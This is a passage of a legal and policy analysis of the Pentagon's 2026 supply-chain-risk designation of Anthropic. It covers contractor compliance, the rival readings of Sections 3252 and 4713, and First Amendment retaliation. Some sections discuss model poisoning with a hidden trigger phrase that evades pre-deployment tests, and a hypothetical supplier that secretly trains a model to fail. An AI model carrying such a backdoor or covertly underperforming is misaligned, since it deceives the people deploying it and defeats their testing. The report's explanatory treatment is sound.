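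The airlines may legally keep Claude, but the company would then have to maintain two versions of its product and keep military questions out of the one that uses Claude. For a company of 60 people, it could be cheaper to drop Claude for everyone, so Davies's ban could affect civilian customers she had no power over.

The old code is the hardest question. The company owns it and it runs without contacting Anthropic, so it is hard to call the code a product "provided by" Anthropic, the phrase the laboratory used. But the government's concession that contractors could write military software with an ordinary Claude license applied only to the Section 3252 designation. Davies's ban on using Anthropic products in contract work is probably broad enough to forbid writing software that way.

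Wolff and colleagues, citing a declaration by Michael, read the Section 4713 designation as covering how a contractor builds its products as well as what it delivers. Under that reading, the question for a company is whether Claude is "touching, in any way" its work on the contract. They also said contractors often cannot tell which lines of code Claude helped write, and cannot cleanly remove them. An order to remove code already written with Claude could therefore mean rewriting the whole product.

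The most plausible reading is that contractors may keep finished code but must stop using Claude for new work on the contract, since a ban on "use" most naturally applies to what people do after it takes effect. The Pentagon has some reason to want a broader ban. It told Judge Lin that it feared Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model, which could in principle plant a subtle flaw in code that would remain after a contractor canceled its Claude license. But a rule based on this fear would have to cover years of existing software, and the published wording doesn't clearly go that far.

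Even the moderate reading leaves some cases unclear. Suppose in October the programmers use Claude to improve the airline version and then copy the improvement into the Air Force version. They have not used Claude on the defense contract, but the Air Force receives new code that Claude helped write. The published wording of the memos and the laboratory's notice does not settle whether this is allowed. The company would do best to describe its practice to the larger contractor and ask for a written answer.

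### The risk of signing

Many of the questionnaires ended with a certification that cited the False Statements Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum penalty is generally five years in prison. Mayer Brown warned that a careless or incomplete response could bring "real exposure".

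An honest mistake is not a crime under this law. A company that searched its systems, kept a record of the search and missed one supplier's program is in a much better position than one that ticked "does not use" without looking. The danger is greatest when signers must certify as certain something they can't check. The repair-software company can check its own servers, but it has to take its suppliers' word about theirs. The larger contractor then relies on the company's certificate when it signs its own.

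The wording of the forms made this worse. Mayer Brown had seen a checkbox form on which a contractor could arguably tick either box, depending on how it read the sentence. Other requests went beyond what the contract required, and some went to companies whose contracts lacked the relevant clause. The firm advised contractors to state which contracts they had checked and what they had assumed, and to certify only what they had verified. This is sound advice, though a small supplier may find it awkward to return a customer's form with conditions attached.

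### Who pays for the removal

Contractors may be able to recover some of the cost through an equitable adjustment, a change in a contract's price or schedule to reflect work the government has added. They have a fair argument because the government had encouraged them to adopt Claude. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* points out that the GSA had put Claude on its approved vendor list and that the Pentagon was pressing for more commercial AI.

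To recover its costs, a contractor must tie them to a specific contract, not to general disruption, and have written direction from the contracting officer. A company that started removing Claude in March, before anyone had written to it, had the best chance of meeting the deadline but might have had no claim for the money. Waiting for a letter protected the claim but could leave the company only a few weeks to do the work.

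There is no public total for what contractors spent. The closest measure is an estimate by Wolff and colleagues that some companies would need at least six months to replace Claude and reach the same level of security. Davies's 180 days would barely have covered that, and the 54 days in the laboratory's notice would have been far too short. The estimate comes from lawyers whose clients wanted the designation overturned, and it describes the hard cases. A company that used Claude only to summarize documents could have switched much sooner.

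### Effects on contractors, rivals and Anthropic

Some contractors began moving away from Claude before the exact rules were clear. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that by 26 March defense contractors were reviewing their reliance on Claude and in many cases looking to end it. The trade associations told both courts that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, but they did not say how many or name any members.

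Among large contractors, General Atomics passed the order on to its suppliers, and Palantir kept its customer by replacing Claude in Maven with competitors' models. The choice was harder for companies whose products depended on something Claude did especially well. According to the associations, many members had found no adequate substitute for some uses.

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the restrictions stood, its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

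The government did not rebut the revenue figures, but they are forecasts Anthropic made while seeking relief in court. They assume that it could do no business with any federal agency or defense contractor, which never fully happened. The injunction blocked the widest restrictions from 2 April, and the Section 4713 designation leaves contractors free to use Claude for other customers. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin answered that this was because of her injunction. Both points are fair, so it is hard to say how much the ban has cost Anthropic. The lost work for the Food and Drug Administration suggests that some of the damage came from fear of the government rather than from any rule that applied to the customer.

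Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that two small AI companies, EdgeRunner AI and the 19-employee startup Smack Technologies, were suddenly hearing from military officials and from investors who had ignored them before. Tyler Sweatt, who runs a company called Second Front that helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, described "a massive increase in demand". These accounts come from executives with something to sell, and they describe meetings and inquiries rather than signed contracts. The Pentagon's larger known deals for classified networks went to companies such as OpenAI and Google.

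Other small firms may have drawn the opposite lesson. Scarpelli (2026), writing to the D.C. Circuit for the Association for Competitive Technology, argued that the designation could make small businesses less willing to bring new technology to the government. A startup can welcome the Pentagon's calls and still worry about the consequences of a dispute with it.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The trade associations filed their brief two weeks later, and much of it reads as a reply. They argued that many companies were being harmed by a dispute that concerned only Anthropic's terms of sale. They also pointed out that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, which traditionally means buying on commercial terms.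 If a disagreement over such terms can lead to a designation, they wrote, technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk.

Before the associations filed their brief, government lawyers had told the court that the designation only kept Anthropic's software out of the performance of Pentagon contracts. They were right about its legal scope, but contractors still have to search for the software, replace it and sign for the result. The September ruling did not reassure the industry. CCIA, one of the four associations, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that vendors who openly put limits in their licenses could now face the same treatment as Anthropic.

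## What counts as a "supply chain risk" in law

Contractors had to search their systems for Claude because Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In everyday speech, that could mean any supplier that might let a customer down, including one that goes bankrupt. Congress defined the term more narrowly in Section 3252 and somewhat differently in Section 4713, which it passed about eight years later. Two courts applied these definitions to Anthropic and reached opposite results, with Emil Michael's four-page memorandum as the main evidence in both cases.

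### The two definitions

Both laws describe a danger that someone will tamper with technology and so affect how it works. They differ in a few important words:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
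| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What is at risk | National security systems | Information technology in general, and the data on it |
| Which court reviews the decision | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

"Adversary" means an enemy or opponent, but "any person" includes a loyal American company. "Subvert" also implies undermining something, while "manipulate" can describe innocent acts, such as working with a spreadsheet or a camera. The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on whether Congress meant "manipulate" in that innocent sense.

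Even when a supplier fits the definition, the Secretary can exclude it under either law only after finding in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A supplier should therefore not be excluded if it poses only a small risk, or a risk the Pentagon could manage by testing its products.

After making these findings, the Secretary can exclude the supplier from the purchases each law covers, whether it sells directly or through another contractor.

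The laws also protect suppliers differently. Under Section 4713, a company normally receives notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The Secretary can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and Hegseth did so. Section 3252 requires neither, but the Secretary must consult procurement officials and explain the decision to Congress. Judge Lin presumed that Congress left out the usual procedures because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process.

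Anthropic contested the Section 3252 designation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. It had 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit over the other designation.

### The threats Congress had in mind

In 2010 Congress worried that the Pentagon exposed military networks to attack by buying much of its technology from a global industry. A Senate report warned of "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects that suppliers might introduce, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A typical case would be a router that secretly copies messages to a foreign intelligence service. The buyer can't see the defect, and a contract won't deter a supplier that is working for an enemy. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for carrying out the law described the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists,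 or other hostile elements".

In a motion that CCIA quotes, Anthropic argued to the D.C. Circuit that Congress had similar threats in mind in 2018 and meant the later definition to guard against hostile states and "other bad actors", not an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries.

The government had used comparable powers mainly against foreign companies. Congress barred Huawei's equipment in Section 889, and the Pentagon put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a list of Chinese military companies. Both actions relied on other laws, so they don't settle what Section 3252 or Section 4713 allows. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the 2018 act "rarely used". In February, Amodei said the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company.

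This history helps Anthropic, but it can't decide the case by itself. Congress often writes a law with one threat in mind and chooses words that cover others. An American company could also sabotage a military system, and it would be odd if the Pentagon had to keep buying from that company just because it was American.

### Emil Michael's case against Anthropic

Michael completed his memorandum on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation on X. Judge Lin found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The file also included a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, but she found no evidence in that report of the risks Michael described.

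Michael's argument has three premises: Anthropic could alter or disable Claude, the Pentagon might not notice because AI models are opaque, and Anthropic had shown it could not be trusted. If all three are true, the conclusion is reasonable, because a supplier that could sabotage a weapon system, had a reason to do it and was unlikely to be caught would be dangerous whatever its nationality.

#### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

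Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called this "reasonably likely".

Anthropic replied with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, which the government offered nothing to rebut. According to Ramasamy, once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what users type. It also can't send out a small update overnight, as an ordinary software maker might, because changing Claude's behavior means training a new model.

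Michael's next declaration, a week later, no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the danger of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic would supply a new version with hidden harmful behavior.

This is a more plausible danger, because Anthropic does control how it trains Claude. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. Before it does, it and the cloud companies test the model on prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

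Such tests cannot rule out poisoning, because a model trained to fail only when its input contains a rare phrase could answer every test question normally. But the government gave the court no evidence that its testing was inadequate. It had also begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious code, and did not claim that the audit had found any.

#### Are AI models too opaque to check?

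Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

He was wrong about drift in a model already in use, because a deployed Claude model doesn't learn from new data. A replacement might perform worse, but the Pentagon could compare the two before switching.

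The broader point about the opacity of language models is sound. Judge Lin accepted that they can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that this danger grows with less supervision. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

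But opacity doesn't justify singling out Anthropic, since the government conceded that competing models are just as risky. Judge Lin added that many suppliers of conventional defense software could also slip an unwanted function into an update unnoticed.

#### Had Anthropic shown that it could not be trusted?

Since competitors posed the same technical risks, the case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust. Michael described a risk that grew from a "potentially manageable" business negotiation to an unacceptable threat. He said it increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company allegedly asked for a role in approving operations. It increased further when the company became hostile in the press, and finally when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

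The terms are weak evidence of a plan for sabotage. Anthropic had stated the two limits openly, and the Pentagon had used Claude under them and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The alleged approval role was an arrangement that Michael said Anthropic's leaders had described in December, in which the Pentagon would telephone the company to ask for an exception. Criticism in the press may make a supplier unpleasant to work with, but it doesn't make tampering much more likely. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to keep control of the Pentagon's systems.

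The question about the operation deserves more weight because it concerned Claude's use in combat. Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An official might reasonably want to know what the executive had meant. But Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object, and Michael himself wrote in his memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If so, the two limits did not prohibit it.

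Government lawyers later pointed to Amodei's angry message to his staff about OpenAI's deal. It can't have influenced the designation, which Hegseth signed the day before the message leaked.

Nobody showed that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or prepared to. However, the evidence does not rule out that Anthropic would interfere with a model, and both laws concern risks, so the Pentagon did not need to wait for an attack.

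Michael also supported his conclusion with a shorter argument that didn't depend on secret tampering. He wrote that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" would give it an "operational veto", and that this by itself "triggers the legal definition" in Section 3252. The courts therefore had to decide whether a restriction that a supplier openly puts in a contract can be a supply chain risk.

### Judge Lin: the law is about covert acts

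In her August ruling, Judge Lin held that a supplier's open stance on contract terms cannot make it a supply chain risk, at least under Section 3252. She read the law's text as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Senate's concern about malicious code supported this reading. A supplier that states its limits before signing lets the buyer refuse them, which a saboteur would not do.

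The government also argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way in the talks. Judge Lin called this an "inferential leap". She found that the Pentagon's only evidence was that the company had insisted on its terms and an employee had asked about one operation. She was willing to give the department "maximum deference" on national security, but found no articulable reason to suspect a covert attack.

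She was also concerned that the government's reading would let the Secretary designate any supplier he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust. The conditions in Section 3252 would then no longer restrain him, and he could bypass the protections that contractors normally have when an agency tries to exclude them. If he only wanted Claude off his systems, he could use his ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help.

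Judge Lin wrote that a technology vendor does not become a "potential adversary" by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly. Her ruling leaves open that an American company could be an adversary, for example if it secretly put harmful code into a weapon system.

Judge Lin's ruling does not rest only on the definition. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks. He did not claim that the regulation had changed or that the under secretary for intelligence was unavailable. Judge Lin also found the Pentagon's decision arbitrary because its reasons conflicted with the evidence and changed during the case. A higher court that preferred a broader definition would still have to address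 these problems.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the decision gives too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it can exist even when the supplier is completely honest, so it doesn't make the supplier an adversary.

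### The D.C. Circuit: what a supplier does, not why

Four weeks later, Katsas and Rao upheld the Section 4713 designation in an opinion by Katsas. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition. The majority held that Section 4713, the 2018 law, was broader.

According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires secrecy or bad intentions. An AI developer that trains its model to refuse a task fits both definitions, because it arranges the model's design so that the model declines to do something. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

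Katsas then considered how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, a set of principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic has also blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because some government users had already had requests refused, Katsas found ample support for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a risk.

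Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch" did not change his mind, because the company shapes Claude's behavior again each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could keep an old version it had tested, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a strong reply, because models improve every few months. A military that must keep upgrading will depend on its supplier's future choices, even if the supplier can't change the model now in use.

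The majority's reasoning is weaker where it connects training to the two limits. For Pentagon users, those limits were only in the contract, so treating them as tampering with Claude required a prediction about later versions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas made one, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

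The refusals show that Anthropic can build limits into a model, which nobody disputes. They are weaker evidence that it would do so secretly or unilaterally to a military customer. The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. The majority could answer that Section 4713 covers a risk that a person "may" act, and that the Pentagon was entitled to be cautious. How convincing the majority's decision is depends largely on how much evidence a court should require for such a fear.

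### Judge Henderson's dissent and the dictionary

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. In Section 4713 the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function. Courts often assume that a general word at the end of a list covers things of the same kind as the specific words before it, so she read "otherwise manipulate" to cover other "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", such as a hidden backdoor that doesn't quite amount to sabotage. She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

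Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that Henderson found that the 2018 act did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it also violated Anthropic's right to free speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary appears to be mistaken, since a judge who believed that would have had little reason to dissent on the statute.

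The list of verbs supports arguments on both sides. "Maliciously" modifies only one of them, so Congress arguably chose not to require a bad motive for the rest. A company can also "extract data" for harmless reasons. On the other hand, if "manipulate" means arranging or controlling a product in any way, it already covers the verbs before it, and Congress had no need to mention sabotage. Reading "deny" broadly raises a similar problem, because in computer security the word usually refers to cutting off legitimate users, as in a denial-of-service attack, and not to a seller declining to offer a feature.

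Henderson called the majority's version a "sterilized definition". She wrote that under it, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable is "a certainty" rather than merely a risk. The next AI supplier would then have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same designation.

She has a good point about breadth. Nearly every software company controls how its product works and prohibits some uses. A mapping program may not run without a license, and a cloud service may block attempts to attack other customers. If such controls fit the definition of a supply chain risk, almost every software company meets it. Designation then depends on the Secretary judging that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. These requirements still matter, but they leave him much more freedom than a definition limited to saboteurs would.

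Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority's dictionary meanings do not reflect the threats that Congress, in hearings, reports and debates, said it wanted to address. CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, wrote that the ruling had turned a protection against foreign cyber espionage into a way to pressure suppliers.

Judges routinely begin with ordinary meanings, so using a dictionary is not a mistake in itself, and Frazier acknowledged that legislative history does not settle a case. But a dictionary may list several meanings for a word. "Manipulate" can mean operating something skillfully or influencing it by unfair means, and only the surrounding words can show which one Congress intended. Here they favor Henderson's reading.

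The majority's best textual evidence is the change from "adversary" to "any person". Congress already had the Section 3252 definition when it wrote the 2018 act, and presumably widened it on purpose. But this change affects who can pose a risk, not what they must do to pose one. "Any person" would cover a dishonest American supplier, or an employee acting alone, without covering an honest seller's published terms. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" helps the majority more, though perhaps it does not remove the need for deception.

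Anthropic warned in its October rehearing request that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court takes the case, it could adopt Henderson's reading without changing anything Judge Lin decided.

### Statute, evidence and deference

The law firm Jones Walker wrote in April that the two courts' early rulings were each right on their own terms. This is partly true of the final decisions too. The two laws define "supply chain risk" differently, so a company could fairly count as a risk under one and not the other. The D.C. Circuit also said it could accept Judge Lin's view of Section 3252.

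Differences between the statutes account for only part of the disagreement. Both statutes require, in almost the same words, a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the courts demanded different amounts of explanation for that finding. Judge Lin saw only boilerplate statements on this point and held that Hegseth had not made a reasoned decision. Katsas accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break". He thought the alternative, examining every use of Claude by every main contractor, would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

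The courts also had somewhat different records. Both had Michael's memorandum, and both knew that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials for the Section 4713 designation on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing that refusal as well as the designation. It also put more weight than the other court did on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude, and on press reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid.

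These differences in the record seem less important than how the judges interpreted the facts they shared. Both courts considered future versions of Claude. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's power to test and reject a new version kept the danger under control, while Judge Katsas saw the need to install new versions as the danger. Both could have reached their conclusions with a correct understanding of the technology.

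Deference, the extra weight judges give to an official's expertise, probably explains much of the rest. According to CCIA, the majority held that assessments of national security call for "more deference". It treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Lin also accepted that the government deserves deference, but she wanted a reason connecting Anthropic's conduct to sabotage before she would defer. On her approach, the Pentagon might well have lost under Section 4713 too, for failing to consider less intrusive measures. It is less clear that Katsas would have upheld the designation under Section 3252, since even a very deferential judge would have to find an "adversary".

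### A supplier that discloses its limits and one that hides them

Suppose that two American companies sell the Pentagon a model for planning air missions, and neither wants it used to choose human targets. The open company puts this limit in its contract. The secretive company signs an "any lawful use" clause and then trains its model to give vague answers whenever someone asks it to choose a target. No court has ruled on such a pair, but the opinions suggest how each case would come out:

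| Supplier's conduct | Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252 | The majority's reading of Section 4713 | Judge Henderson's reading of Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the limit in the contract only | Not a risk | Can be a risk, if officials reasonably fear that it will build the limit into the model | Not a risk |
| Discloses the limit and trains the model to refuse | Probably not a risk | Can be a risk | Not a risk |
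| Promises every lawful use but secretly trains the model to fail | Probably a risk, if the company counts as an adversary | A risk | A risk |
| Sets no limit, but could add a hidden one later | Not a risk without some reason for suspicion | Possibly a risk, depending on how far officials trust it | Probably not a risk without some reason for suspicion |

All three readings can cover the secretive company, although the word "adversary" in Section 3252 is a somewhat awkward fit. The company's engineers may be patriots who acted out of conscience. But they still deceived a customer about a military system, which is close to the concern in the 2010 Senate report, and a court could reasonably call them adversaries for that purpose. Henderson's reading avoids the problem because it depends on deception, not on the supplier's loyalties.

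The readings differ on how to treat a company that discloses its model's limits. Under the majority's reading, disclosure is no defense, because a disclosed limit can stop the model from working just as a hidden one can. This is a reasonable concern for a commander, who needs the model to answer either way. But the Pentagon can plan around a disclosed limit. It can buy another model for choosing targets, keep this one for fuel and routes, or refuse the contract. It may not discover a hidden limit until a mission goes wrong.

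A definition that treats open and secretive companies alike could also discourage candor. Officials can designate a supplier only for a danger they know about or suspect, so a company that discloses a limit in writing risks designation while one that hides it may go unnoticed for years. The government has reason to encourage disclosure, since its lawyers raised the danger of undisclosed guardrails at the 30 July hearing before Judge Lin, which Parloff covered for Lawfare. Anthropic's two limits were in its contracts, where the Pentagon could read them.

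## Whether the exclusion was a purchasing decision or a punishment

Both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose its own software. Anthropic offered to help with a handover, and Judge Lin, who ruled against the government on nearly everything else, wrote that the department could pick any AI vendor it liked. If Hegseth had let the agreements lapse and bought ChatGPT, Anthropic would have had little basis to sue. Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, conceded that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business."

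Hegseth went beyond changing suppliers when he labeled Anthropic a security risk and told every military contractor to stop dealing with it. The president also barred the company from all federal agencies. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out. The government replied that it had lost trust in a supplier that refused an essential term. Judge Lin agreed with Anthropic in August, but the D.C. Circuit, reviewing a narrower measure, agreed with the government in September.

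### When losing a contract is retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech, even through actions it could otherwise take freely. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this protection to government contractors, in a case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized the county that hired him. A county generally may not replace a hauler because of his opinions, though it may replace one who charges too much.

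Under the test in Judge Lin's August opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

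*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, March 2026) argued that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something they think wrong is not automatically punishing speech. On that view, a company that quietly turned down "all lawful uses" and lost its government business would have a weak First Amendment claim, however badly the government had behaved. But the post thought Anthropic did have evidence for a speech claim, because it read Trump's "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as near-admissions that the administration also objected to what the company expressed.

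On 26 February Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained why. The constitutional dispute is largely about whether the government was responding to the refusal or to the public explanation.

### Protected speech and a chilling response

Judge Lin counted Amodei's January essay, his *New York Times* interview, his statement of 26 February and Anthropic's private statements to the Pentagon about its two limits as protected speech. Government lawyers replied that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because the parties were negotiating a contract. She rejected this, citing Supreme Court decisions on union bargaining and on a New York regulator who pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. Business dealings can involve questions of great public importance, and speech about how far a government should go in using powerful AI is clearly protected.

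The government didn't dispute that its actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told the court that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

In April the D.C. Circuit observed that Anthropic had not shown that its own speech was chilled during the lawsuit. This is compatible with Judge Lin's finding, because the appeals judges were considering what harm Anthropic would suffer while it waited for a decision, whereas the retaliation test depends on how a person of ordinary firmness would react. A company with billions in revenue may keep speaking publicly under pressure that would silence a small contractor.

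### The evidence of motive

In March, Judge Lin wrote only that the record "supports an inference" of punishment for criticizing the government in the press, as quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*. By August she had the government's full administrative record and found that the undisputed facts proved such punishment. She relied on what officials wrote and on how and when they announced their decision.

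Hegseth and Trump objected in their posts to both Anthropic's ideology and its contract terms. Hegseth attacked the company's "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and called its stance incompatible with American principles. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin took that phrase to mean pressure through publicity, because the private negotiations had been polite and Anthropic had offered to leave quietly. Her reading is plausible, but "strong-arm" could also describe a supplier of a hard-to-replace product insisting on its terms. Trump complained about Anthropic's terms of service in the same sentence, and Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose.

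The use of social media is stronger evidence of punishment. Hegseth announced the designation there before anyone had made the findings the law requires. Judge Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of the company. A buyer that feared sabotage would have reason to secure its systems before publicly insulting the supplier.

The timing is weaker evidence than she suggested. The posts came one day after Amodei's public refusal, but 27 February was also the deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier. Even if Amodei had refused in a private letter, Hegseth would have had to act or back down that day.

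Anthropic's best evidence is in the official justification. In the memorandum that was the only analysis behind the designation, Emil Michael gave Anthropic's public conduct as a reason to distrust it. He wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and cited its chief executive's public statements. He said the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations and engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin called these passages direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive, and it is hard to read them otherwise. They are stronger evidence than officials' intemperate remarks online, which often have little to do with their formal reasons.

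She also relied on conduct that didn't fit a real fear of sabotage: Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Michael's "very close" email, sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation. By 17 April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might use Mythos. These facts considerably weaken the security rationale. They help less in choosing between the other two explanations, since an official who only wanted better contract terms might also threaten a supplier and keep negotiating.

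### Would a quiet refusal have ended differently?

The government's main defense was that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years and that nobody had acted against the company until it rejected the term. They added that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after his public statements if those statements had been the problem.

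Judge Lin answered that the government had worked under the two limits for two years, and that no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. She attributed the continuing talks to "two separate courses of action" within the government, with Michael pursuing a contract by email while Hegseth and Trump prepared a public punishment. She thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal afterwards, and that this possibility made the punishment look more retaliatory.

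In her remaining answer, she used the government's own argument against it. Its lawyers had said in a court filing that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing on 27 February, and its refusal could not have been the real cause.

This is a fair use of the filing, but it fits poorly with what Hegseth had said in person. On 24 February he had threatened to designate Anthropic only if it rejected "all lawful uses", and the announcement he and Trump made three days later closely matches that threat. The most natural inference is that signing would have prevented the designation, at least for a time. The government's lawyers had good evidence that the refusal caused the designation, but they weakened it by later arguing that a signed contract would not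 have removed the risk.

Judge Lin decided the issue without a trial, which a judge may do only when no reasonable factfinder could see the important facts differently. Because of the ultimatum, her decision to rule without a trial is the most vulnerable part of her First Amendment ruling. An appeals court could agree with her about the memorandum and still think a trial should settle what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

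### The government as customer

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Under the *Pickering* test, from a 1968 case about a schoolteacher, they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations. The Pentagon wanted Judge Lin to apply this more lenient test.

She declined because the government had gone well beyond managing its own contracts. A customer cannot ordinarily tell its other suppliers to stop trading with a company it has dropped. She also thought that making a public example of Anthropic was meant to influence other AI companies and defense contractors, which is closer to regulation than to purchasing. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that actions other than starting, keeping or ending a contract fall outside *Pickering*.

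She then applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. She reasoned that a secret flaw in a military model could not explain a ban that covered agencies with no national security work, or a contractor's purely civilian business. She distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had upheld an order affecting federal unions despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking points. That order had a legitimate security basis and no retaliatory language, whereas the orders before her contained the hostile language themselves.

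Judge Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The correct answer is no, and his hesitation showed what was at stake for other suppliers. Metz had reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic argued the case affected every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

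### Why the D.C. Circuit saw no retaliation

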